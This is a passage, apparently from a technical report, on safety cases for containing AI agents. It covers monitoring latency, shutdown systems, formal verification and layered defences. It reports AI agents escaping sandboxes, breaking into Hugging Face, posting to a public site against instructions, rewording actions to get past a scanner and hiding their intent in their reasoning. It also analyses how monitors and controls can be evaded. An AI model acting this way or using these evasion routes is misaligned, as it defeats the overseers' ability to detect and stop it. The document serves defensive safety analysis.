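Even if the developer removed every shared component, the layers would still face the same agent. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that one collective of agents got through the defences of two companies in the break-in at Hugging Face. Different people had built those defences for different purposes, but the same agents were able to beat both.

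Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes this if we replace hard demands with skilled agents. Suppose one agent in a hundred can beat each layer nine times in ten, and the others succeed once in a thousand. The figures are the same as before, so all three layers fail together on about 0.7 per cent of attempts. In this sense the agent is a common cause of failure, even though it isn't a fault in any layer.

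Measuring each layer's failure rate against the most capable agent it will face prevents differences in skill between agents from undermining the multiplication. The multiplication is still unreliable because some demands are harder for the layers than others, and the agent will look for the hard ones.

Multiplying also assumes that an agent has to beat all the layers in a single attempt. According to OpenAI, the agents in July moved through the research environment step by step until they reached a machine with internet access. An agent that keeps its progress after a failed attempt can beat the layers one at a time. If each attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating a layer, this agent needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 for all three, while an agent that had to start again after every failure would need about a million.

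A developer that wants the larger number has to take away an agent's progress when an attempt fails, by ending the run, wiping the machine, cancelling any credentials the agent could have seen and deleting any files it left for others. OpenAI's agents kept their administrator rights over the package service for more than a week, and during that time anything behind the service had one fewer layer of protection.

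### OpenAI's claim about a single compromise

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls to withstand "a single compromise of a workload or supporting service". Such a compromise alone should not let an agent reach the internet or other internal networks without permission.

This claim is more useful than a multiplied failure rate because it concerns how the system is put together, so an assessor can check it without counting rare failures. The assessor can take each component in turn, assume that an agent has taken it over, and find out what the agent could reach from there. If the agent could reach the internet from any component, the claim is false. The environment that failed in July would not have passed this check, since agents used the shared package service as a relay to the internet.

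But OpenAI described a design and gave no test results. It said that it had "defined and started implementing" the stronger requirements and that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until it had moved them over.

The wording also does not cover two compromises, although OpenAI's agents had combined several weaknesses in July. If two barriers contain the same flaw, an agent that finds it once can get through both. It is also unclear whether "supporting service" includes the identity system, the tools that change the network rules and the accounts of the people who run them. A single compromise would do the most damage in these places.

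In September, a month after OpenAI made the claim, an agent used a misconfigured internal service to question a public chatbot. The agent did not have to compromise the service, so the incident may not contradict the claim as worded. But one weakness still gave an agent unauthorised access to the outside. A better claim would cover any single compromise or mistake.

OpenAI's October red-teaming included the right kind of test, because some agents started outside their sandboxes. The campaign found routes to the internet, and an assessor would want to know how many separate weaknesses the agents needed for each route. If any route needed only one weakness, the August claim was false for that part of the system until OpenAI fixed it.

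To support the claim, OpenAI would need a complete list of its workloads and supporting services, including those that manage identities and configuration. For each one, it would need a test that starts with it already compromised, and a map showing that the next barrier does not rely on the same account, software or administrator. It would also have to repeat the tests after significant changes, preferably with an outside assessor choosing some of the starting points.

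The developer of the cluster could use the same tests to estimate how often the perimeter fails once the virtual machine has failed. Suppose it gives agents control of the machine outside their sandbox in 300 runs, and none gets through the perimeter. By the 3/*n* rule, this failure rate is at most 1 in 100, with 95 per cent confidence. The developer can multiply this bound by the bound on the virtual machine's failure rate without assuming independence, because the tests measure the second term of the formula directly. If the virtual machine's bound also has 95 per cent confidence, the product is a bound with at least 90 per cent confidence.

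The result applies only to runs like those in the test. An agent that breaks out on its own may have credentials or knowledge that the testers did not think to provide, so the perimeter may fail more often. If both failure rates are one in a hundred, their product is one in 10,000. To reach one in a million, the monitor and the shutdown would together have to stop 99 of every 100 agents that got past both barriers.

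## Whether monitoring stops harm in time

An alert that arrives ten minutes after an agent has copied data out is too late to prevent the copying. A developer who claims that the monitor and the shutdown stop 99 of every 100 agents that reach them therefore has to show how often the monitor notices an escape and how quickly the monitor and the staff act.

### The agent's time and the defender's time

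Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, expressed this condition as an inequality in *Time Based Security* (1999):

P > D + R

P is the time an attacker needs to get through the protection, D is the time the defender needs to detect the attack, and R is the time the defender then needs to stop it, including any time staff spend deciding what to do. If an agent needs three hours to reach something it can damage, and detection takes one hour, the response has to take less than two hours.

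Security engineers at nuclear sites apply a similar test, which they call timely detection. A sensor helps only if the guards can arrive before the intruder who triggered it reaches the nuclear material. Only walls between the first sensor and the material give the guards more time, because they don't set out until a sensor is triggered. Similarly, a virtual machine that takes six hours to break out of gives the staff no extra time if the monitor cannot detect the attempt until it has succeeded.

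In the 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, developed a model called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption). It estimates the probability that guards will interrupt an intruder on a particular route. For each step, the analyst enters how long it takes and how likely the sensors are to detect it. An invented escape from the cluster might look like this:

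| Step | Time the agent needs | Chance of detection as the step begins | Time left before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break out of the virtual machine | 6 hours | 50% | 8 hours 10 minutes |
| Find a way across the perimeter | 2 hours | 80% | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Break into an outside system | 10 minutes | 90% | 10 minutes |

The monitor misses all three steps in only 1 per cent of escapes (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1), so it detects 99 per cent. But if the response takes an hour, an alert at the last step comes too late. The monitor misses both earlier steps in 10 per cent of escapes (0.5 × 0.2), so the developer would stop only 90 per cent of the agents.

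EASI also accounts for variation in the times and for the chance that an alarm doesn't reach the guards. If every time in the example has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its average, the developer stops 88 per cent of attempts. If one alert in ten also reached nobody, the figure would drop to 80 per cent. Even that is probably optimistic, because the calculation treats detection at each step as independent, and an agent that deceives the monitor at one step may well deceive it at the next.

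An intruder at a nuclear site does best by avoiding detection until the guards can no longer arrive in time, and then moving as fast as possible. A capable AI agent could do the same. Nuclear engineers can measure how long a crew takes to cut through a real wall, and the measurement stays useful because the wall doesn't change. An AI developer has to estimate how long an agent would need from red-team runs, and a stronger model may be faster than those runs suggest.

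In July, OpenAI reported an internal evaluation in which its model for long-running tasks was told to post its results only to the company's chat system. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on a public website. Staff quickly closed the post, but several outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

### How OpenAI's monitor works

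OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the July evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Diario TI. In August, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also began monitoring every other use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the monitor's four automated stages, each of which uses more computing on fewer cases than the one before:

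- **Activation probes** are the classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms. It also sends on a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag.
- **A reviewing model** reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- **An investigating agent** can read the agent's whole history and run code in isolation to check the evidence. OpenAI has one investigator for security incidents and another for behaviour that deserves research.
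- **A further automated investigation**, used for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This could expose an agent that has falsified its transcript.

NDTV Profit reports that frontier training runs and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. The model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. A turn can last for hours, so D has no fixed upper limit. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

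With that change, OpenAI's targets give a rough value for D + R during a frontier training run. An agent might act just after one check, with the next check 30 minutes away. The alert may take another 30 minutes to reach staff, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and the shutdown takes up to 35 seconds. The total is just over 90 minutes, half an hour longer than the long-running model needed to escape its sandbox. The real figure will often be lower, since urgent alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

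The delay can also be much longer. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can reach staff at any hour. Alerts from other work reach people only during office hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. If the office is open from nine to six on weekdays, an alert raised just after six on Friday could wait 63 hours. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically. In October, OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

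A monitor cannot detect anything in activity it never receives. METR and Redwood Research tested the version of OpenAI's monitor in use until 21 July and found that, between May and July, it may have failed to review about a tenth of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover. They also found that an agent's behaviour could delay a review. They did not assess OpenAI's later changes.

OpenAI's estimate of a 20 per cent computing overhead applies only to the activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors.

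### What the 5 per cent sample can reveal

The random sample lets OpenAI estimate how much its probes miss. OpenAI has published no detection rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that in one month the probes flag 800 real problems, and the reviewers find another 10 in the 5 per cent sample of unflagged activity. Each problem in the sample stands for 20, so the probes probably missed about 200. There were then about 1,000 problems in all, and the miss rate is

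200 / (800 + 200) = 20 per cent

Because ten is a small number, the true miss rate could lie anywhere between about 11 and 32 per cent. Even if the sample had contained no problems, the probes might still have missed some. The probability that *m* missed problems all stay out of the sample is 0.95*ᵐ*, which is 5 per cent when *m* is 58. The developer could therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the probes missed no more than 58 problems.

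This is still a good method, because it uses real activity and doesn't require anyone to guess what the probes might miss. But the estimate counts only the problems that the later stages detect. If the reviewing model misses half of those in the sample, the probes have really missed about 400 problems, and the developer would not know. The more blind spots the reviewing model shares with the probes, the fewer missed problems the estimate will count, even though the monitor as a whole catches less.

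The sample is also poor at catching rare events, since it has a 95 per cent chance of missing a dangerous escape that produces only one piece of unflagged activity. Frontier training and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, so the sample provides no information about how well OpenAI monitors them. To measure that, OpenAI needs to estimate how often the reviewing model misses something, which it could do by sending a random share of the activity the reviewer clears to a more thorough investigator. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks on the monitor.

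### Why most alerts are false

Escape attempts are rare compared with ordinary work, so even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the cluster's monitor makes a million checks a day, and ten of them involve a real attempt. It catches 99 per cent of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. It would then raise about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about ten would be real. At ten minutes an alert, the developer would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts to read them.

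A later stage can solve most of this problem. If it clears 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 99 per cent of the real alerts, the staff receive about 20 alerts a day, half of them real. The added stage also misses a few more attempts and lengthens D. If better alignment cut real attempts from ten a day to one, only about one alert in 11 would be real.

For this reason, a developer should be careful with summary scores. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it flags by the share of good behaviour it does not flag. A monitor that flags half of all behaviour at random scores 0.25. Before the later stage removes any alerts, the cluster's monitor scores 0.99, although 99 per cent of its alerts are false.

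False alarms also lengthen R. OpenAI gives them as its reason for not paging staff around the clock about all of its work. People who have dismissed many alerts may be slower to believe the next one.

### The inequality in three cases

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident with its new monitor running. The monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. D was half an hour and P was over 30 hours, so the staff would have had more than a day to respond. They would still have had time if they had not read the alert until the next morning, but might not have if they had left it for a whole weekend.

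The replay gives no value for R. An earlier alert does not help if staff let the evaluation continue, as they did on 27 June. The result also depends on treating the break-in as the harm. If the safety case counts any unauthorised contact with the internet as harm, an agent outside its sandbox may need only minutes to cause it.

In the 20 September incident, the monitor flagged the agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure had left people confused about whether the run should have stopped.

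Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, the staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false. The alert was true, so the whole response should have taken less than an hour. The agent had reached an outside chatbot before the alert, so even an immediate response could not have prevented that. If the agent had needed another hour to do something worse, the monitor would have detected it in time, but the staff would still have acted too late. For a safety case, the time from the alert to the shutdown therefore matters more than the impressive 15 minutes.

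An agent with the right credential can delete a database or publish a malicious package with a single command, so P is about a second for these harms. OpenAI monitors training asynchronously, so the agent can continue while the monitor reads what it has done. An asynchronous monitor cannot satisfy the inequality for a one-step harm, however accurate it is.

The developer can instead use a control that works before the command takes effect, such as a check that blocks it or a credential that doesn't allow it. It can also lengthen P. For example, holding every outgoing file on the cluster for two hours would give the monitor that long to find a problem. Backups do something similar for deletion, because the loss is permanent only if the agent destroys the backups too.

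### Replays and blind tests

OpenAI ran the July replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A more basic weakness of the replay is that the people who built the monitor already knew what the agents had done, so they could have unintentionally designed it to catch this incident but miss one that unfolds differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks.

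Recorded agents also cannot react to the new monitor, whereas live agents might detect that it had interrupted other runs and change their behavior. The replay is still useful for ruling out inadequate monitors, since one that missed the July agents would clearly be inadequate.

OpenAI used a different kind of replay for its long-running model. It put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, added new safeguards, and let it act again. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model had explored live machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, which the cluster's developer might consider more serious. OpenAI also cautions that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour each time, so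 a run in which the safeguards caught nothing could mean that the model had behaved.

In a blind test, someone outside the monitoring team designs escape attempts that the team has never seen and plants them among real work without warning, at random times that include nights and weekends. The tester records whether the run stopped before the deadline, so one result covers the monitor, the paging system, the staff's decision and the shutdown. If 300 planted attempts are all stopped in time, and they resemble real ones, the 3/*n* rule supports a claim that the response fails at most once in a hundred attempts, which is the rate the cluster needs.

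Three hundred interruptions would annoy the staff and delay the training. The developer could instead use short runs that exist only for the test, as long as the staff can't tell them from real ones. It could also send most of the attempts through the automated stages alone and let a smaller number reach the staff, but it could then claim much less about how people respond.

OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, synthetic transcripts and red teams. It found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those built on two related models, but acknowledged that part of the advantage came from optimising the monitor's instructions for Sol. Test results can similarly overstate a monitor's performance when its developers tune it on the incidents they later use to test it.

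### Shutdown as a separate claim

A monitor can work perfectly while the shutdown fails, as happened in September, so the safety case needs separate evidence for each. Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, could have replaced the automatic stop that failed in September, but it could not have determined whether the run should be stopped. Its 35-second limit starts only when the system receives the instruction to stop, and CIOL notes that detecting a problem and deciding to intervene take additional time.

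The 35-second delay comes from caching. The system stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests, so a job can keep using a permission after someone has cancelled it. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, an agent could produce 3,500 tokens in that time, enough for many short commands. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Raj explains that OpenAI chose to build the control into the servers that run the models because research code is decentralised and changes often, while the servers have fewer and more uniform paths to protect. This makes the claim easier to check, because an assessor can examine a few paths instead of thousands of jobs. It also means an agent cannot prevent the shutdown merely by interfering with its own job.

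The claim fails if a model can run on servers that do not request permission from Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, says that OpenAI continually checks for this. It also says that a monitor can send the stop instruction without waiting for a human decision. In November, servers used for frontier research already had to refuse every request while Control Room was down, and OpenAI planned to extend this rule to other research within days.

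That rule does not help if an attacker takes control of the system and uses it to approve jobs. The developer therefore has to show that an agent cannot reach the accounts that run the system. To measure the stopping time, the developer could stop randomly chosen jobs every week, including some at the busiest hours, and record how long each keeps producing output. It could also switch Control Room off to confirm that everything stops. That test is expensive, but without it the developer might discover only during a real breakdown that one group of servers keeps running.

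### When every step looks acceptable

Many controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking a person to approve sensitive ones. In July, OpenAI explained why such controls were not enough for its long-running model. A scanner had blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then reworked the attempt so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and openly stated that purpose. Each step could look acceptable by itself even though nobody would have approved the result.

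The problem would remain even if the control judged every action correctly by its own rule. For example, one job may be allowed to read a confidential file and write to a shared folder, while another may be allowed to send that folder's contents to a contractor. All three actions are allowed, but together they leak the file. To rule this out, the developer would have to support a claim about every sequence of actions the agent could put together, and there are far more sequences than individual actions.

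The whole-trajectory monitor that OpenAI added can pause the session for the user to examine. Judging the whole trajectory is better than judging single actions, but it often delays detection. In the example, nothing is wrong until the confidential text is in the shared folder, and by then only one step remains. The developer should therefore measure the available time from the first action that makes the sequence recognisable, not from the agent's first action. The developer can gain time by preventing the dangerous combination of actions, for instance by not letting any job that reads confidential files write to a shared folder.

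### If the reasoning becomes harder to read

The earliest sign of an attempt is often the agent's plan, which it may write in its reasoning before acting. A monitor that reads the plan can raise an alert with plenty of time to intervene. However, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising bad intentions in a model's reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags it. This avoids training the model to hide its intent from the monitor, but it sometimes rewards the flagged behaviour.

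OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier models. The company warned that similar declines in monitorability in future models would soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors", as quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, considers the loss of insight into models' reasoning a bigger deal than the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI told Axios that it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often.

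The decline weakens any safety case that relies on the agent revealing its plan in its reasoning. In the EASI example, suppose the monitor detects half of all attempts at the first step because it can read the agents' plans. If the plans no longer appear in the reasoning and the monitor detects only 10 per cent of attempts at that step, the share of agents stopped in time falls from 90 to 82 per cent, even though the later steps are as visible as before.

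Activation probes don't need written reasoning, but OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The developer could measure its monitor's timely detection rate both with and without the reasoning, and use the lower rate in the safety case. Removing the reasoning might help, since Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions without it. The developer would need to repeat the measurement for each new model and decide in advance how low the rate can fall before training must stop.

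## Layers proved correct by mathematics

Tests of a layer cover only the inputs somebody tried, and an agent can choose others. If the layer's software is small enough, the developer can instead prove that it enforces a rule whatever an agent sends it.

Suppose the cluster's export point may release at most 100 files during a run. Its program keeps a count that starts at zero. When a request arrives and the count is below 100, the program adds one and releases the file. Otherwise it refuses. The proof that the count never passes 100 has two parts:

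- The count starts at zero, which is within the limit.
- If the count is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the program adds one only when the count is below 100.

Together these cover every possible series of requests. A tester who tried a billion of them would have covered almost none.

Real programs have too many cases to work through by hand, so engineers write the proof in a language that a computer can check step by step. If the proof misses a case, the check fails.

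Unlike the 3/*n* rule, a proof does not depend on tests that resemble the real demands. A property proved for every request also holds for one that a very capable agent finds after a month of searching. The developer doesn't have to worry that the agent held back during testing, because the proof involves no agent.

A rule can also depend on what has already happened. For example, it might forbid a job from writing to a shared folder once the job has read a confidential file. A proof that the rule holds would cover every sequence of actions, including those in which each step looks harmless. *Tether* (2026) presents a verified engine for policies that track an agent's history in this way.

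### An agent that can act only through a fixed list

An agent's model produces only text, and a program called an agent framework turns that text into actions, such as reading a file or calling a tool. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that one such framework enforces its rules whatever the model produces.

The framework accepts only typed actions, which come in a few fixed kinds, each requiring specific details. Reading a file, for example, requires a file path. For the proof, Moon and Varshney replaced the model with an empty procedure that may return any action of these kinds at any time. The framework has to follow its rules whatever the procedure returns, so the proof does not depend on the model's alignment, training or intelligence.

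The proof uses PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, with four kinds of action. An agent may read files only inside its workspace, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a set number of steps. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

The proof compares a simple model of what the rules allow with a description of how the framework carries out actions. Dafny checks that the simple model never breaks the rules, that the model and the description start in matching states, and that every step the framework can take matches a step of the model for the same action. The framework therefore never breaks the rules either, by the same reasoning as for the count of exported files. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in. When Moon and Varshney tested the Python code on a mixture of permitted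 and forbidden actions, it carried out only the permitted ones.

To apply the proof to a real system, Moon and Varshney have to assume that the agent can affect the outside only through the framework's typed actions, an assumption they call effect exclusivity. This is another form of claim 2 in the developer's tree. If an agent can open a network connection through other software, the proof is still valid but the agent is not contained. Bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware could also let the agent bypass the framework, so they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox.

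They argue that their guarantee, unlike alignment or monitoring, does not weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the framework itself, but a stronger agent is better at finding the bugs that make effect exclusivity false, as the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited suggest. So the developer still has to red-team everything underneath the framework, and do it again for each new model.

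The guarantee also weakens as the list of actions broadens. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that it fails if the list includes a general command such as "run this program". The agents in the cluster need that command because they write and run programs all day. A proof about their framework could show that every program runs inside a virtual machine, but containment would then depend on the virtual machine.

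Someone also has to write the rules in a form that Dafny can check, and Moon and Varshney had two Claude models do this. Three automatic tests screened out rules that were empty or too lax. In four runs on two example agents, everything passed. But the rule template had no field for some of what one agent did. When the Claude model could see that agent's program, it left the nearest field blank. The rule then applied to an empty list, which made it automatically true, so Dafny accepted the proof even though the rule checked nothing. Moon and Varshney reported this fault and proposed a further test to catch it.

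An assessor therefore has to read the rule as well as confirm that the proof passes. It also helps to break the software on purpose, for instance by letting it read a file outside the workspace, and see whether the proof then fails.

The assessor should also ask which program the proof covers. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* (2026) describes a free tool for containing coding agents. The tool's makers call its design verified because a machine checked a model of it, but the program people install is separate and has its own bugs. Moon and Varshney avoid most of this gap by generating the running code from the verified code. They still have to trust Dafny's translation and the small program that turns the AI model's text into typed actions.

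### A proved kernel and what it assumes

If containment depends on the virtual machine, the obvious next step is to prove correct the software that keeps virtual machines apart. The best-known attempt is seL4, an operating-system kernel small enough for a full proof. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the original effort took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, and that the work grows with the square of the specification's size. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so nobody is likely to prove a whole cluster correct this way.

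The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification requires. For some processors, they also proved that the kernel stops one program from changing or learning another's data without permission. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists most of the assumptions these proofs rest on. The table shows how the proofs' main limits apply to the cluster.

| Limit of the seL4 proofs | What could go wrong in the cluster |
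|---|---|
| They do not cover timing | Agents in separate virtual machines pass secrets through how long operations take |
| They cover a single processor core | The servers have dozens of cores |
| They assume that devices with direct access to memory behave | A network card overwrites part of the kernel |
| They leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code | The kernel starts in a state that the proofs do not cover |
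| They assume a suitable configuration | An engineer gives two agents access to the same memory, and the kernel correctly lets them share it |

The limit on timing is a practical problem, because OpenAI's red-team agents passed secrets through a processor's cache in October. Flaws in the hardware can also undermine any software that runs on it.

These limits have mattered in practice. The seL4 project reports no case of the verified code failing to meet its specification since the team finished the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code. The July release notes from seL4 (2026) list two critical faults. One could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors, even in verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the cache-handling code is correct. The other let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program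 that manages it, run its own code inside the kernel. It affected only an unverified configuration for 64-bit x86 processors, the type in most servers.

A developer cannot yet avoid that problem by choosing a verified configuration for the same processors. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the 64-bit x86 configuration does not support virtual machines. The 64-bit Arm configuration does, and the seL4 project has announced that its security proofs are complete, but its reference platform is a small embedded computer.

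### One tested layer and one that may be perfect

A developer who has proved a layer correct should still allow for the chance that the proof missed something. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed how to combine that chance with the failure rate of an ordinary layer.

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, and it was allowed to fail at most once in a thousand demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might have been able to argue that it was perfect, which Littlewood and Rushby define as never failing however long it is in use.

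For a pair like this, they showed that

P(both fail) ≤ P(tested layer fails) × P(other layer is imperfect)

A perfect layer never fails, so the two layers can fail together only if the other layer is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect layer fails every time the tested layer does. They can then multiply the probability that the tested layer fails on a demand by the probability that the other layer is imperfect. This works because imperfection is a property of the whole layer, so it doesn't affect which demand arrives next or make the tested layer more likely to fail on it. The method doesn't work for two layers that are both known to be imperfect, because a demand that is hard for one may be hard for the other.

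Suppose the tested layer fails on 1 per cent of demands, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the proved layer is imperfect. They fail together on at most

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one demand in a thousand. This is an average over two very different possibilities. There is a 90 per cent chance that the proved layer is perfect and the pair never fails. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is imperfect, and then the pair may fail on as many as one demand in a hundred. At a thousand demands a day, the developer would see either no joint failures at all or up to ten a day.

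The 10 per cent chance that the layer is imperfect is a judgement that should reflect how much the proof covers, how simple the layer is and how far the developer trusts the specification. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admitted that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. If the layer ever fails a test, the chance that it is imperfect becomes 100 per cent.

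They also add a term for causes that affect both layers, such as a shared misunderstanding of what the system must do. In their example, the tested layer fails once in 1,000 demands, the other layer has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and the common causes contribute 1 in 100,000. The total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from the common causes.

Some agent security systems already pair a fallible layer with a stricter one. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an experiment in which agents tried to get permission to write to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, but Nvidia's OpenShell software rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. Because OpenShell had only one mistake to correct, the experiment is little evidence that it would correct every mistake.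 *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes the OpenShell researchers' work on analysing permission changes mathematically, which could eventually support a stronger claim.

### If the agent chooses its demands

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about reactors and aircraft, which do not look for flaws in their own safety systems, and their result applies to "a randomly selected demand". Only part of their reasoning holds for an agent in the cluster, which might look for such flaws.

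A perfect layer never fails, whatever demands the agent places on it, so the agent can get past both layers only if the proved layer is imperfect.

The multiplication fails. An imperfection cannot influence a random demand, but it can influence an agent that has found it. The agent will send demands that exploit the flaw and, among those, look for one that also beats the tested layer. The 1 per cent came from other demands, and the true figure for these could be close to 100 per cent. The bound then becomes

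1 × 0.1 = 0.1

or 10 per cent, a hundred times worse than before.

This weaker bound is still useful because it applies to the whole run. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the proved layer is imperfect, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that any agent ever gets past it, however many attempts the agents make. A layer with a failure rate of 1 per cent offers no comparable protection against an agent that searches for its weak point. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the result to a "quasi-perfect" layer that may fail extremely rarely. That extension can't be relied on here, because an agent needs to find only one of the rare demands on which the layer fails.

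The developer can recover some of the lost factor by repeating the kind of test that measured the perimeter after the virtual machine had failed, this time switching off the proved layer and letting agents as capable as those in the cluster attack what remains. This attack should be no harder for an agent than getting through a flawed version of the proved layer. If 300 runs without a failure again support a failure rate of at most one run in a hundred, multiplying by 10 per cent gives one run in a thousand, plus an allowance for common causes.

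None of this gets the developer to the target of one escape per million demands. Even if the chance of an imperfection were 1 in 10,000, the lowest value that Littlewood and Rushby called credible, the expected escape rate could be a hundred times the target, because an agent that found the flaw might escape on every later attempt.

### Harm that the rules permit

The main objection to relying on proofs is that a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and an agent can do harm without violating that specification. In July, OpenAI's agents built their message board using only their permissions to install packages. A proof that the agents could send the package service only permitted package commands would have remained correct while they did this. Heiser concedes that nobody can prove that a specification meets all of people's expectations of a system, because those expectations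 are informal.

Littlewood and Rushby describe how the pilots' main instrument displays on American Airlines Flight 903 went blank for a while in May 1997, as the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, because its designers thought such a roll implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the system triggered a reset that blanked the displays. The monitor had worked exactly as specified, so proving that its software met the specification would not have prevented the failure.

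They conclude that the match between a rule and the event it stands for can never be perfect, because it is better in some cases than in others. This is worse for the cluster than a small probability of error, because an agent can look for the cases where the match is bad, and the proved layer will let it through every time.

Defenders of proofs can reply that a narrow guarantee still removes whole classes of failure. Suppose a developer has proved that, while training continues, the export point releases only one whole-number test score between 0 and 100 for each job. An agent could still send a message by getting answers wrong on purpose. Each score can carry between six and seven bits, so a thousand jobs could carry about 800 bytes, enough for a stolen password. Sending a terabyte of model weights would take more than a trillion jobs. The proof therefore makes stealing the weights through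 the export point impractical for any agent, however capable, though it does not stop smaller leaks.

Experience with verified software supports this reply. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists common programming errors that the proof rules out if its assumptions hold. They include buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Attackers have long used these to run their own code. The seL4 project also cites tests of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor). In about six years of processor time, the testers found no instances of a type of bug that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

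The reply is convincing where the developer can state the harm as a simple rule about what crosses a boundary. Weight theft and forbidden network connections fit fairly well. Persuading a researcher to copy a dangerous tool onto a laptop does not, because the harm depends on what the tool does and what the researcher believes. The developer could therefore focus its limited proof effort on the export point and the perimeter, and rely on the monitor and the staff to check the content of permitted actions.

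## Software controls compared with hardware safety systems

Even a perimeter that has been proved correct enforces only the rules it is given, and an administrator can change those rules from a laptop. Reactors, radiotherapy machines and nuclear weapons have hardware safety systems that nobody can change that way. These are physical devices or fixed circuits that force a safe state without relying on the software they guard against.

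### A network rule and a relay

Suppose the developer of the offline cluster fits a relay, an electrically operated switch, to the only cable connecting the cluster to the rest of the company. While current flows through the relay's coil, the contacts stay closed and data can pass. When the current stops, a spring pulls the contacts apart and nothing can pass. The table compares the relay with the perimeter's network rules, which are a software-defined control.

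| Property | Network rules | Relay on the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | Far more than anyone could test | Two |
| Who can change it, and from where | Anyone with the right account, from wherever the account works | Someone standing next to it |
| Loss of power | Depends on the equipment | The connection opens and traffic stops |
| How people find failures | By testing particular requests, or after an incident | By switching it off and checking that traffic stops |
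| Time to update | Minutes | Days or months |
| Judging what traffic means | To a limited extent | Not at all |

The number of states has the largest effect on a safety case. A technician can test both states of the relay in a minute, but a perimeter with 300 on/off rules has about 10⁹⁰ possible configurations, far too many to test. The relay can still fail because its contacts weld together or its springs weaken, but engineers can calculate a failure rate from measurements, as they do for a valve.

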